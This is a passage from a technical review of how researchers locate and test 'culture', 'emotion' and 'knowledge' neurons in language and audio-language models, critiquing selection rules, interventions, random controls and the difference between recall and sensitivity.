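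They remove two kinds of unwanted neurons. The first kind helps with any multiple-choice question, so they score every neuron again with only the answer options left in the prompt, and subtract this from the original score. The second kind only processes country names. They find these neurons with short reading exercises in which the answer is a country mentioned in the text, and exclude those that score in the top 1%. The speech studies could use the same kind of control, such as a task in which the model has to say which of two voices is louder.

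The resulting sets contain less than 1% of the scored neurons. The table below shows accuracy on cultural questions from categories not used to select the neurons, and on CommonsenseQA, a test of general common sense. Guessing would score 25% on the cultural questions and 20% on CommonsenseQA.

| Model | Cultural questions: intact | Culture neurons off | Random neurons off | CommonsenseQA: intact | Culture neurons off | Random neurons off |
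|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 64.2 | 37.9 | 63.6 | 79.7 | 75.1 | 79.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61.4 | 40.0 | 62.2 | 80.9 | 79.3 | 78.4 |
| Qwen3 14B | 66.0 | 35.8 | 65.5 | 81.8 | 75.2 | 80.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.2 | 32.2 | 57.8 | 76.7 | 52.0 | 72.8 |
| Phi-4 | 63.9 | 35.1 | 63.3 | 80.4 | 70.6 | 78.9 |
| Falcon3 10B | 58.0 | 35.5 | 57.6 | 79.7 | 71.9 | 78.9 |

Scores on cultural questions drop by 21 to 30 percentage points, while random sets of neurons of the same size have very little effect. The damage is fairly selective in most of the models, but Llama 3.1 8B lost 28 points on the cultural questions and 25 on CommonsenseQA, so "culture neurons" is a poor name for the neurons found in that model. Yamamoto and colleagues note that CommonsenseQA contains some cultural questions, which may explain a few points of its drop but not all 25.

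To find neurons for one culture, they kept the neurons whose score for that culture was at least half a standard deviation above their average across all 16 cultures. On average across the six models, switching off the Mexican neurons hurt performance most on questions about Mexico and second most on questions about Spain. Emotions may overlap in a similar way, and a selector that assigns each emotion a separate set of neurons would hide this.

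The list of neurons also depended on the data. When Yamamoto and colleagues repeated the selection in Gemma 3 12B with a dataset about etiquette, they got 7,989 neurons, compared with 8,087 from the everyday questions. The lists shared 1,347 neurons, far more than the hundred or fewer expected by chance, but five out of six neurons on each list were not on the other. Switching off the neurons on either list lowered accuracy on all the cultural tests.

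They also tried to reproduce the results of two methods based on firing entropy, but switching off the neurons these methods selected had a negligible effect on the cultural benchmarks. This result favors gradients over firing rates, but other differences between the methods could explain it. The entropy methods selected their neurons from ordinary text in six languages, while the tests were questions in English. Some of their sets were also tiny, with 60 neurons for Danish culture compared with more than 2,000 in each gradient-based set. And in the earlier study of vision-language models, switching off neurons chosen by firing rate did have an effect. A fair test would keep the data and set sizes the same and change only the scoring rule.

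### Neurons that help and neurons that hinder

A neuron's effect on the output can be positive or negative, but most selection methods ignore negative effects. Li, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, use both, calling a neuron good if it makes the correct answer more likely and bad if it makes that answer less likely.

The NeuronLLM method uses integrated gradients with 16 steps on multiple-choice questions. F is the probability of the correct option relative to the other three, ignoring the rest of the vocabulary. A neuron that only makes the model more likely to answer with some letter raises all four options together, so it does not raise F. The method also runs each question with the options in three different orders and adds up the scores, which reduces the influence of lucky guesses. It then discards neurons that help on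 some examples and hinder on others, and keeps those with the 100 highest and 100 lowest scores.

The tests covered finding names in text, splitting sentences into phrases, judging sentiment, and common-sense reasoning. Li and colleagues zeroed good neurons and doubled bad ones to make a model worse, and did the opposite to make it better. Each intervention changed 100 neurons, about 0.03% of the feed-forward neurons in LLaMA 2-7B. The figures below are average changes in that model's accuracy, relative to its original accuracy.

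| Neurons changed in LLaMA 2-7B | Drop when making it worse | Gain when making it better |
|---|---|---|
| Good only | 42.1% | 14.3% |
| Bad only | 44.6% | 10.8% |
| Both | 51.4% | 16.7% |

Neurons chosen for their high activations had essentially no effect in either direction, which agrees with Yu and Ananiadou's findings. A version of Dai and colleagues' method produced a drop of 12.8% and a gain of 6.0%.

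The result for good and bad neurons together is probably too favourable. Li and colleagues tried mixtures from all bad to all good in steps of 10%, and reported the best mixture for each result. With only 100 test questions per task, the best of eleven attempts will look good partly by luck. The results for one kind alone don't have this problem, and are enough to show that bad neurons exist and matter. Doubling the bad neurons reduced LLaMA 2-7B's accuracy slightly more than zeroing the good ones did.

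Improving the models was much harder than damaging them. Changing both good and bad neurons improved LLaMA 2-13B by 9.2%, while silencing only the bad ones improved it by 3.7%. Some neurons helped with one task and hindered another, so a neuron is "good" or "bad" only for a particular task.

Amplifying a set of neurons chosen by firing rate to make speech angrier also strengthens any neurons in the set that push the output away from anger. With a signed score, an experimenter can identify these neurons and turn them down while amplifying the ones that push toward anger.

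### Learning the ranking

Arora and colleagues start from the complaint that gradient estimates are cheap but can miss the components that matter. Their alternative, Matryoshka attribution (September 2026), learns the ranking by trial and error. It needs pairs of inputs with different correct answers, and it works like this:

1. Every component starts with a score of zero.
2. At each training step, the program picks a random number k of components to keep. It turns the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to k, with higher scores getting higher weights.
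3. It runs the model on the first input of a pair. A component with weight 1 works normally, one with weight 0 takes the value it had on the second input, and the rest get a mixture of the two.
4. It measures how well the original answer survives, and adjusts the scores to preserve it better.

Because k keeps changing, the same ranking has to work for both small and large sets. The name refers to Russian dolls, since the larger sets contain the smaller ones.

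At the method's first step, all the weights are equal, so every component is the same fraction of the way between the two inputs. With plain gradient descent, the first update averaged over k equals integrated gradients with extra emphasis on the middle of the path, shifted so that the scores average zero. After that, the scores differ, and the program measures each component while replacing most of the low-ranked ones. Interactions between components can then change the ranking, which they can't do in a single pass of integrated gradients.

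The method scored 5.6 on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a public test of how well such rankings identify the parts of a model that perform a task. The runner-up scored 1.95. The main metric is higher when the original answer stays ahead of the alternative as the set grows. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that this metric is flawed because it has no upper limit and large sets dominate it. They added a second metric, compactness, which is higher when a small set is enough to preserve the answer. Integrated gradients came close to their standard method on compactness and sometimes beat it, depending on the type of component. Their method scored higher when they made small values of k more common in training.

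The weaker gradient methods' rankings largely agreed with the learned ranking on attention heads but clearly disagreed on feed-forward blocks. This comparison treated each block as a single component, so it doesn't show how well gradients rank the neurons inside one. But the emotion neurons are in these blocks, so it would be unwise to rely on activation times gradient there without checking it against the exact effects of a sample of neurons.

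### What it would take in an audio model

Both speech-emotion studies rank neurons only by firing statistics. An effect-based score would be easy to add for recognition. F could be the logit of the number that stands for "angry" minus the average logit of the other four. One forward and one backward pass per clip would give activation times gradient for all 530,432 neurons, and 16 steps of integrated gradients would take perhaps an hour or two for the whole set of clips.

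Such a score would also make the filter for correct answers less necessary. Even when the model answers "happy" to an angry clip, the gradient of the "angry" logit indicates which neurons raised that logit and which lowered it. The selection could then include the clips of cold anger that the filter discards.

Conversion is harder because the output is a voice. The natural F is the probability of "angry" according to a separate emotion recogniser, but the model chooses its audio tokens one at a time, and a gradient cannot pass back through those choices. One alternative is to take an angry and a neutral recording of the same sentence, encode both as audio tokens, and define F as the model's log probability of the angry version minus that of the neutral one. The gradient of this F would reach the Thinker's neurons because the Talker receives the Thinker's internal vectors. This method would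 also avoid the shortage of successful angry conversions, because the experimenters would supply the angry recording.

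## What switching a neuron off or up can show

Ranking neurons by firing rates or gradients produces a list of candidates. Experimenters then change those neurons while the model runs and see how the output changes. The kind of change matters, because two reasonable choices can give opposite results for the same neuron.

### Five ways to change a neuron

At each token position, neuron n adds g_n · v_n · w_n to the residual stream. The usual interventions leave v_n and w_n alone and replace the gate activation g_n with a new value g′. The neuron's contribution then changes by

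(g′ − g_n) · v_n · w_n

For several neurons in one layer, the total change is the sum of the changes from each neuron. Substituting the new value for each kind of intervention gives the following.

| Intervention | New gate activation | Change in the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing (deactivation) | 0 | −Σ g_n · v_n · w_n |
| Mean replacement | m_n, an average value | Σ (m_n − g_n) · v_n · w_n |
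| Scaling (amplification) | (1 + α) · g_n | α · Σ g_n · v_n · w_n |
| Adding a constant | g_n + α | α · Σ v_n · w_n |
| Clamping from below | the larger of g_n and c | Σ max(c − g_n, 0) · v_n · w_n |

In their recognition study, Zhao and colleagues use zeroing and scaling. Zeroing is scaling with α = −1, so the effect of both depends on the neuron's gate value g_n for that input. Adding a constant has an effect that doesn't depend on g_n, so it changes the stream even where the gate is closed. The sign of v_n determines whether it adds or subtracts w_n.

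The next table shows how much of w_n each intervention adds at three positions, with α = 1, an average of 0.8 and a floor of 1.

| | g = 2, v = 0.5 | g = 2, v = −0.5 | g = −0.1, v = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal contribution | 1.0 | −1.0 | −0.05 |
| Change from zeroing | −1.0 | +1.0 | +0.05 |
| Change from mean replacement | −0.6 | +0.6 | +0.45 |
| Change from doubling | +1.0 | −1.0 | −0.05 |
| Change from adding 1 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
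| Change from clamping at 1 | 0 | 0 | +0.55 |

Doubling changes the activation almost entirely where the neuron was already active, while clamping changes it only where the neuron was quiet. Mean replacement can switch on a neuron that was off, as in the last column, so it isn't just a mild form of zeroing. Adding a constant or clamping also makes v_n affect the output at positions where a closed gate normally suppresses it. Training put little pressure on v_n to be meaningful at those positions, so the result may be close to noise.

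These are only the immediate changes. A set of emotion neurons usually spans many layers, and a change in layer 5 alters g and v for every neuron in later layers, including others in the set. Each block also rescales the stream to a standard size before using it. If the stream has length 10 and an intervention adds a vector of length 10 at right angles to it, the new length is about 14.1, so the stream's original contents reach the next block about 29% weaker. A large enough amplification therefore disturbs the whole model, whatever the added vectors represent.

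### From an intervention to a cause

Studies that find neurons for anger, or for a language or a fact, mostly rely on the same argument:

1. The neurons are selective. They are more active for anger than for other emotions.
2. Removing them harms the recognition of anger and nothing else.
3. Increasing them makes the answer "angry" more likely.
4. Therefore, they are part of how the model recognises anger.

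On its own, the first premise establishes only a correlation. The second shows that the model's accuracy on anger depends on these neurons having roughly their usual values. It doesn't show that they carry information about anger, because the model could also depend on a neuron that has the same value for every voice. The third shows that the vectors these neurons add can push the output towards "angry", but the neurons may never do this in ordinary use.

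The three premises are much stronger together. If the neurons' activity varies with anger, and the model recognises anger less accurately when they are switched off and answers "anger" more often when they are turned up, the simplest explanation is that it uses them to reach that answer. This is still an inference to the best explanation, and other neurons may contribute more. Zhao and colleagues describe zeroing as a test of necessity, but if it only lowers accuracy somewhat, the model can still recognise anger in many clips without the neurons.

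### The dispute over knowledge neurons

Researchers have argued longest about this inference for facts. Zeroing the neurons that Damai Dai and colleagues found for a fact made the right word less likely and left other words largely unaffected. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran the same search for a point of grammar. They used 1,000 sentence pairs such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses", and found one BERT neuron for the singular and one for the plural. The search returned the plural neuron for every noun they paired with "these" or "those".

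Zeroing the plural neuron made most singular words more likely and plural words less likely, including plural words that weren't used to find the neuron, such as "both" and "several". The right word nearly always remained more likely than the wrong one. In the worst case, the model's accuracy fell from 100% to 94.8%. In tests on facts cited by Niu and colleagues, changing the knowledge neurons produced the intended new answer in only 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

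Zeroing the neuron also made "scattered" less likely, a word that can go with a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but occurs more often with plurals. Niu and colleagues conclude that such neurons store patterns of word use, which they refuse to call knowledge, and that the rest of the model determines the final output. Their objection is partly about the word "knowledge". By the standard above, the plural neuron is a cause, since changing it shifts the probabilities in the expected direction even for new words. But it is a weak cause, and "plural" isn't quite the right name for it.

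A second objection is that even a successful change may not confirm that a behaviour was located correctly. Researchers often locate a behaviour in some part of a model, change that part, and take the resulting change in behaviour as confirmation. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether the location matters. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, completes correctly, and located each one with causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject's name so that the model no longer gives the right answer, then restores the original values in a few layers at a time to see which layers bring the answer back. They then used ROME, which rewrites the weights of one feed-forward block, to replace each fact with a false one.

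Rewriting facts scored 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last. Success on a given fact at a given layer was almost unrelated to where tracing had located the fact. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Erasing or strengthening facts gave similar results. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and that an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute.

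Niu and colleagues later agreed that tracing is unreliable, and showed that successful edits can be shallow. After ROME made GPT-2 XL complete "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", the model still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". Another edit made it recommend a lawyer for a toothache, but it still recommended a dentist for tooth pain. They reject Hase and colleagues' suggestion that understanding a model better may not help to change it, and blame the habit of editing only feed-forward blocks.

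Rewriting a layer's weights is a different operation from amplifying neurons during a run, so these numbers don't apply to speech, but the same reasoning does. If amplifying the anger neurons makes the model answer "angry", amplifying some other set might do so just as well, and only trying other sets could rule this out. Zeroing neurons is less open to this objection because it adds no new information that could override the rest of the model.

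### Four neurons that would fool the tests

In a small invented model, it is possible to know what each neuron does and check whether the tests would find it out.

If two neurons do the same job, like a and b in min(a + b, 1), removing only one changes nothing. An experimenter whose selector finds just one will wrongly conclude that it doesn't matter.

Real models also compensate for missing components while they run. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers knocked out one attention layer during the recall of a fact, another attention layer had a larger effect than before. The paper then raises the question of which layer is responsible for the answer, the one that has the effect in the intact model or the ones that compensate afterwards. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) describes a form of repair that needs no backup. For example, an early component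 might add 1.0 to the score of an answer, and a later component might respond by subtracting 0.7. Removing the early component also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. The early component's direct contribution was 1.0, but the figure that matters for controlling the answer is 0.3.

Suppose a neuron is always active, with the same value for every voice, and later layers need it to work at all. Zeroing it reduces accuracy on anger from 70% to 20%, and accuracy on the other four emotions also falls to 20%. A test on anger alone would seem to give very strong evidence that the neuron is specific to anger. Switching off neurons chosen by firing rate had a similar effect in one of the three models that Zhao and colleagues tested on speech emotion recognition.

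A neuron can be selective for an emotion even if later layers don't use its output. Such a neuron might fire at 60% of positions for anger and 5% for other emotions, so every sensible selector would rank it near the top, but its vector w_n points in a direction that later layers don't use. Zeroing it has no effect. Zeroing one neuron of the redundant pair has no effect either, so the experimenter can't distinguish the two cases without removing more neurons at the same time. Amplifying the unused neuron a little also does nothing, but amplifying it a lot weakens everything else in the stream through the rescaling. This could change the model's answers in ways that look like an effect of the neuron.

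**A neuron for which zero is an abnormal value.** Its gate activation is 1 for angry voices and 3 for all others, and the score for "angry" is 2 − g. The model answers "angry" when the score is positive:

- In the intact model, the score is 1 for angry voices and −1 for the rest, so every answer is right.
- With the neuron at zero, the score is 2 for every voice. The model calls them all angry, and accuracy on anger stays at 100%.
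- With the neuron at its average, which is 2.6 if the five emotions are equally common, the score is −0.6 for every voice. The model never answers "angry", and accuracy on anger is 0%.

Both interventions destroy the same information. Here, a value of zero signals more anger to the next layer than an angry voice does, so it isn't neutral. If the intact model had missed some angry clips, zeroing the neuron that distinguishes anger would have raised accuracy on anger.

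### Controls

Removing any two thousand neurons might do some damage, so experimenters also remove random sets of the same size for comparison. A random set should also match the selected set in activity, and ideally in the length of the vector Σ g_n · v_n · w_n that the experimenter removes. A neuron with a contrastive margin of 0.2 must fire at 20% or more of positions for its emotion, while many randomly chosen neurons may hardly fire at all, so zeroing them removes almost nothing from the residual stream. The sets should match layer by layer, because the same change can do more damage in some layers than in others.

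In the recognition study, Zhao and colleagues average results over five random sets of neurons that match the selected set only in size. They didn't match the sets by layer because that takes extra work and computing, and because pilot checks with matched layers gave similar results. They don't mention matching the sets by activity.

Neurons for sadness, chosen by the same rule from the same model, are often a better control for anger neurons than random ones, because they are likely to be similar to them in activity and position. If switching off either set harms the model's performance on anger equally, the effect isn't specific to anger neurons. This comparison covers only the emotions in the test, so neurons that the model needs both for anger and for understanding the words would still pass it.

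A model's accuracy on one emotion can also fall without any loss in its ability to detect that emotion. Suppose a model labels 70 of 100 angry clips as angry, along with 40 of 400 other clips, and an intervention reduces these figures to 50 and 14. Accuracy on anger has dropped by 20 percentage points, and accuracy on the other emotions may have risen. But d′, the standard measure of how well a listener separates two kinds of signal, is 1.8 before and after. The model separates angry clips from the rest as well as before, but labels fewer clips as angry. Experimenters have to report the wrong answers as well as the right ones to show this.

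*CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026), a study of languages, shows how much a random set and a cross-effect can change the reading of a result. It aims to define language-specific neurons by functional necessity rather than activity. Its method works backwards from the output, dividing the model's score among the neurons layer by layer so that the total stays the same. It selects neurons whose shares are concentrated in a few large values for one language but not for others. Le and Li zeroed the selected neurons in LLaMA2-7B and gave the model multiple-choice tests on which guessing scores 25%. The intact model scored 45.8% in English, 34.7% in Chinese and 37.2% in Vietnamese. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

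| Neurons switched off | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| English set | −11.0 | −6.7 | −9.1 |
| Random set of the same size | −3.3 | −2.9 | −0.4 |
| Chinese set | −2.1 | −1.6 | −3.8 |
| Random set of the same size | −2.0 | −3.1 | −1.2 |
| Vietnamese set | −10.6 | −6.5 | −14.9 |
| Random set of the same size | −0.9 | −2.0 | −1.2 |

The English set does far more damage than random neurons, so it clearly matters to the model, but it is hard to call it specific to English. The model lost about half of its margin above guessing in English, but roughly 70% in Chinese and 75% in Vietnamese. The Chinese set harmed Chinese less than random neurons did. Only the Vietnamese set behaves more or less as the argument requires, and more clearly in the chat version of the model. Le and Li reused the same neurons there and found a drop of 12.0 points in Vietnamese and less than 3 in each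 of the other languages.

Le and Li summarise each result with a score that combines the damage to the target language with how far it exceeds the worst damage to any other language. They write that their method always beats random sets on this score, but in their results the Chinese set scores 0.08 and the random one 0.15. The score can also be high when a set damages every language. If the model performed equally well in three languages and switching off a set reduced all three to zero, that set would score about 0.67, higher than any value they report. Switching off neurons chosen by firing entropy changed no test by more than 1.2 points, so activity alone was even worse at identifying neurons the model depends on.

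**Graded reductions.** Multiplying the gate activations by 0.9, then 0.75, then 0.5 is more informative than going straight to zero. Small reductions mostly keep a neuron within its normal range, so if it makes an ordinary contribution, they should already do slight harm. The harm is easier to see in the probabilities of the answers than in accuracy, which changes only when the top answer does. With the invented neuron whose values are 1 and 3, the model's answers would instead stay correct until the neuron had lost a third of its activity, and then the model would call every voice angry. With redundant neurons, the experimenter can also vary how many to suppress, and may see no effect until the set includes all of them.

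### Emotion neurons in text models

Two studies have applied these tests to emotion in written dialogue. Both used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a version of the entropy rule that takes the top 1% of neurons, but their results conflict sharply.

In *Do Large Language Models Have “Emotion Neurons”?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) used about 294,000 short dialogues that another language model had written to express one of six emotions. Three models checked the labels. The researchers used 95% of the dialogues to find the neurons and the rest for testing. Masking the disgust neurons reduced accuracy on disgust from 96.11% to 37.22%. Masking the happiness neurons had almost no effect on accuracy on happiness, and masking the anger neurons slightly improved accuracy on anger. In the larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, accuracy on disgust hardly changed, while accuracy on surprise fell from 93.17% to 73.83%.

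So the second premise holds for only some emotions, and which ones depends on the model. Lee and colleagues explain the failures by compensation, with other neurons taking over when the selected ones are removed. They may be right, and they correctly warn that a missing effect doesn't prove that a model has no neurons for an emotion. But compensation could explain any null result, so it needs a separate test, such as removing the suspected substitutes at the same time as the selected neurons.

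Lee and colleagues' data also show that overlap between two sets is weak evidence that one can replace the other. When they masked each emotion's own set in the 8B model, it lost most of its ability to label disgust but none of its ability to label anger, even though the two sets overlapped by 48%. The shared neurons may matter mainly for disgust. Alternatively, masking the anger set may push doubtful dialogues towards the label "angry", which would raise accuracy on anger without improving recognition.

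The graded tests, on the 70B model, are more convincing. Masking 1% of the neurons for surprise lowered the score by over 20 points, and masking 5% lowered it by only another point or two. For surprise, most of the effect therefore comes from the top-ranked neurons. For anger, the loss grew from about 2 points to between 4 and 5. Masking the surprise neurons in only the bottom layers lowered the score by 4.15 points, and in only the middle layers by 10.46, compared with 20.75 in all layers, so no single part of the model accounts for the whole effect.

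Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?*, added four rhetorical devices to the six emotions and used existing collections of text. Masking the neurons for a category mostly raised the model's accuracy on that category. The table shows each change in percentage points.

| Category | Zeroing | Mean replacement | Adaptive masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | +5.46 | +6.79 | −9.25 |
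| Sadness | +4.32 | −1.13 | −8.63 |
| Anger | +7.92 | +5.84 | −10.14 |
| Fear | +1.22 | +5.37 | −7.85 |
| Surprise | −2.85 | −3.59 | −11.42 |
| Disgust | +3.47 | +5.62 | −14.26 |
| Metaphor | +3.37 | +5.62 | −7.29 |
| Hyperbole | +4.49 | +2.25 | −13.48 |
| Humour | +10.67 | +7.23 | −4.28 |
| Sarcasm | −4.17 | −5.78 | −10.61 |

In the same model, masking disgust neurons lowered accuracy by 59 points in one study and raised it by 3 in the other. The texts differ, but the rule for selecting neurons may matter more. Lee and colleagues follow the usual entropy rule, but the formula printed by Zheng and colleagues uses raw firing rates instead of shares. Under that formula, a neuron that never fires or fires at every position gets an entropy of zero, the best possible score. If their code follows the printed formula, many of their emotion neurons would be nearly silent or nearly always active.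 Zeroing the nearly silent neurons could hardly change accuracy by several points, so the nearly always active ones would have to cause most of the changes.

Their mean replacement is also unusual. It sets each masked neuron to the average activation of all the other neurons in its layer, rather than to its own average, which would be the more obvious choice. For a neuron that is normally quiet or normally very active, the layer average can be as abnormal as zero.

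Zheng and colleagues blame the masking methods. They conjecture that groups of neurons complement each other, and that zeroing some neurons completely makes others compensate, while mean replacement leaves some information behind. Their adaptive method weakens neurons instead of removing them. It also selects them differently, by the difference in average activation between target and other sentences, and takes the top 10% instead of 1%. If accuracy on a development set doesn't fall, the method raises its selection threshold and weakens the neurons further. With these settings fixed, accuracy fell in all ten categories on the test data, and again on five other datasets.

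This shows that the damage carries over to new texts. It is poor evidence that the neurons matter for their category, because the procedure adjusts the intervention until it does harm. A random 10% of neurons might give the same result after the same tuning. Zheng and colleagues don't report that comparison, nor do they report how masking one category's neurons affects the other categories. They changed "causal validation" in an earlier version of their abstract to "functional validation" in the published one.

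They also tested the third premise by adding a fixed amount to each selected neuron's activation, equal to a multiple of its average activation on sentences of the target category. The model then assigned more sentences to that category, for both emotions and rhetorical devices. But they measured success by the share of all sentences that the model placed in the target category, so a model that called every sentence angry would score 100% for anger.

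## Switching emotion neurons off and up in speech recognition

The most direct causal test for emotion in speech is the recognition study by Zhao and colleagues, which appeared at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026. They switched off each emotion's neurons, then turned the same neurons up, and each time checked the other emotions as well.

The researchers used three open models, each with a 28-layer decoder: Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3. The clips came from IEMOCAP, MELD (dialogue from a television comedy) and MSP-Podcast (podcast excerpts). The five options were anger, happiness, sadness, neutral, and either frustration (for IEMOCAP) or surprise (for the other two).

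The test sets had the same number of clips for every emotion, 200 each for IEMOCAP and MELD and 500 each for MSP-Podcast. None of these clips were used to select the neurons. The unmodified models got between 45% and 65% of the clips right, depending on the model and the corpus. A program read the option number from each reply and counted a reply with no usable option as wrong, so accuracy falls both when a model starts to produce nonsense and when it confuses two emotions.

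Reshuffling the option numbers for every clip was a sensible precaution, because a model can favor one option regardless of the right answer. In *PolySpeech-100* (2026), a benchmark of speech understanding in more than 100 languages and dialects, Step-Audio-2 chose option B far too often, while Qwen2.5-Omni's answers were balanced.

### Deactivation

Zhao and colleagues zeroed the 0.5% of neurons that each selector ranked highest for an emotion. The self-effect is the change in accuracy on an emotion's clips when that emotion's neurons are zeroed, such as the change on angry clips when the anger neurons are zeroed. The cross-effect is the average change on the same clips when another emotion's neurons are zeroed. The table gives the self-effect first and the cross-effect second, in percentage points, averaged over the emotions and the three corpora. Random sets belong to no emotion, so they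 have only one figure.

| Selector | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Kimi-Audio | Audio Flamingo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.32 | −0.51 | −0.13 |
| Firing rate | −7.62 / −7.33 | +0.27 / −0.55 | −34.62 / −35.30 |
| Firing entropy | +1.04 / +0.04 | −0.81 / −0.92 | −6.49 / −1.88 |
| Mean deviation | −13.09 / +0.19 | −13.63 / −1.27 | −15.17 / −1.96 |
| Contrastive margin | −13.50 / +1.75 | −11.65 / +0.44 | −14.63 / +0.70 |

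Mean deviation and the contrastive margin find neurons whose removal harms recognition of one emotion and has little effect on the others. This holds in all three models, and is much more consistent than the results of the studies of emotion in text.

Selecting neurons by firing rate fails in the way the formula suggests. Switching off the selected neurons lowers Audio Flamingo 3's average by 35 points, from 53.6% to about 19%, which is no better than guessing. The loss is just as large whichever emotion's neurons are switched off, presumably because the method selects nearly the same neurons for every emotion. On Kimi-Audio, it selects neurons that have little effect, and it isn't clear why.

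The effects differed greatly between corpora, which the averages don't show. With the contrastive margin, Qwen2.5-Omni's self-effect was −19.6 points on MELD, −13.5 on IEMOCAP and −7.4 on MSP-Podcast.

Zhao, Koehn and colleagues (2026) later ran a similar experiment in *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, with the same three models and a fourth, MiniCPM-o-4.5. It included English clips from MSP-Podcast, with fear in place of surprise and only 50 examples per emotion to select neurons. They excluded the prompt's words from the firing counts, which removes one source of spurious differences between emotions. The table compares the self–cross gap (the self-effect minus the cross-effect) in the two studies.

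| Model | First study, MSP-Podcast | Follow-up, English MSP-Podcast |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | −7.8 | −10.5 |
| Kimi-Audio | −12.3 | −13.2 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | −15.1 | −7.4 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | not tested | −5.8 |

The effect appears again in every model, but its size depends on the details. In Audio Flamingo 3, it is half as large as before.

### How much the random sets prove

The random sets match the selected ones only in size. Zhao and colleagues reply that matching by layer made little difference in their pilot checks, though they give no figures. This is plausible, but it doesn't address matching by activity, which matters more. The sets chosen by firing rate are the same size as the random ones, yet Audio Flamingo 3 lost about 35 points when they were switched off. So a near-zero effect from a random set may only show that most neurons are quiet most of the time, not that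 the model can spare any 0.5% of its neurons.

The neuron sets for the other emotions are a better control than the random sets. With the contrastive margin, switching them off leaves accuracy on angry clips unchanged or slightly higher, so the evidence that the effect is specific to one emotion does not depend on the random sets.

A stricter control would shuffle the emotion labels and then select neurons by the same rule, which would produce sets with no real tie to any emotion.

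### Fewer "angry" answers, or worse recognition of anger?

Accuracy on the angry clips alone is recall, the share of those clips that the model labels "angry". It can fall just because the model uses that label less often for every kind of voice. Recall on the other emotions then rises a little, because some clips previously mislabeled as angry now get the right label. The contrastive margin produced this pattern in all three models.

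The size of the effects doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose a test has 200 clips for each of five emotions. The intact model correctly answers "angry" on 100 of the 200 angry clips. On the other 800 clips, it wrongly answers "angry" 100 times and gives the correct label 400 times. These numbers are close to Qwen2.5-Omni's averages. Its accuracy was 46%, so it made about 540 errors per 1,000 clips, or about 108 for each of the five answers.

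With the published changes applied, recall on anger falls by 13.5 points, to 73 clips correctly recognized, and recall on the other emotions rises by 1.75 points, to 414 clips. These figures don't determine how many of the non-angry clips the model still labels angry, so the table shows two possibilities.

| | Intact model | "Angry" is only rarer | Anger is harder to tell apart |
|---|---|---|---|
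| Angry clips labelled "angry" (of 200) | 100 | 73 | 73 |
| Other clips labelled "angry" (of 800) | 100 | 54 | 86 |
| Other clips labelled correctly (of 800) | 400 | 414 | 414 |
| Recall on anger | 50% | 36.5% | 36.5% |
| Precision of "angry" | 50% | 57% | 46% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.15 | 1.15 | 0.90 |

Precision is the share of "angry" answers that are right. The formula for sensitivity is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

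The hit rate is the recall on anger, the false-alarm rate is the share of other clips labelled "angry", and z converts a share into standard deviations on the normal curve. d′ is 0 − (−1.15) = 1.15 for the intact model, −0.345 − (−1.495) = 1.15 for the second column, and −0.345 − (−1.24) ≈ 0.90 for the third.

In the second column, 46 clips lose their wrong "angry" label and 14 of them (30%) end up with the right one, compared with the 25% expected from picking at random among the four remaining options. So the figures for Qwen2.5-Omni are about what we would expect if the model recognised anger as well as before but gave that answer less often. In the third column, which also fits the published averages, only 14 clips lose the label, all of them end up correct, and sensitivity drops by about a fifth.

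Suppose that "angry" and the other answers only became rarer, and that the clips that no longer received those answers were spread evenly over the remaining options. The same rough calculation, using each model's average accuracy, then gives expected cross-effects of about +1.6 points in Qwen2.5-Omni, +1.1 in Kimi-Audio and +1.4 in Audio Flamingo 3. The actual figures are +1.75, +0.44 and +0.70. The shortfall in the last two models could mean that they really recognise the emotion less well.

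It could also come from a bias towards answering "neutral". On the English clips in the multilingual study, Kimi-Audio labelled 81% of neutral clips correctly and Audio Flamingo 3 labelled 82%, compared with 25% for Qwen2.5-Omni. Zhao and colleagues found such high scores in three of their four models and attribute them to a strong bias towards "neutral". A model with that bias would label most of the freed clips "neutral", and few of those labels would be correct.

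Recall can mislead when systems overuse a label. *VocalAffectBench* (Debaupte, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026), from the company Besimple AI, tested six audio systems on 280 acted clips with seven possible labels. The systems recognised 76% of the neutral clips, a higher share than for any other label. But they answered "neutral" in 45% of all cases, and only 24% of those answers were right. For "fearful", recall was only 15%, but precision was 78%.

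Neuroscientists have met the same ambiguity when they silence parts of the brain. Nam, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Somatosensory cortex shapes perceptual decision bias via the superior colliculus*, trained mice to lick one spout for yes if something had moved a whisker and another for no if nothing had. When the experimenters silenced the area of cortex that receives the whisker's signal, the mice made more mistakes, but they also answered yes less often when nothing had touched the whisker. Their bias had shifted, while their average sensitivity showed no reliable change, so the extra mistakes did not clearly show a loss of feeling. Mice trained with the spouts reversed showed the same effect, which rules out a preference for licking on one side.

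Shuffling the option numbers rules out the possibility that the anger neurons merely affect how likely the model is to choose a particular number, such as option 3, but they could still affect how likely it is to choose the word "angry".

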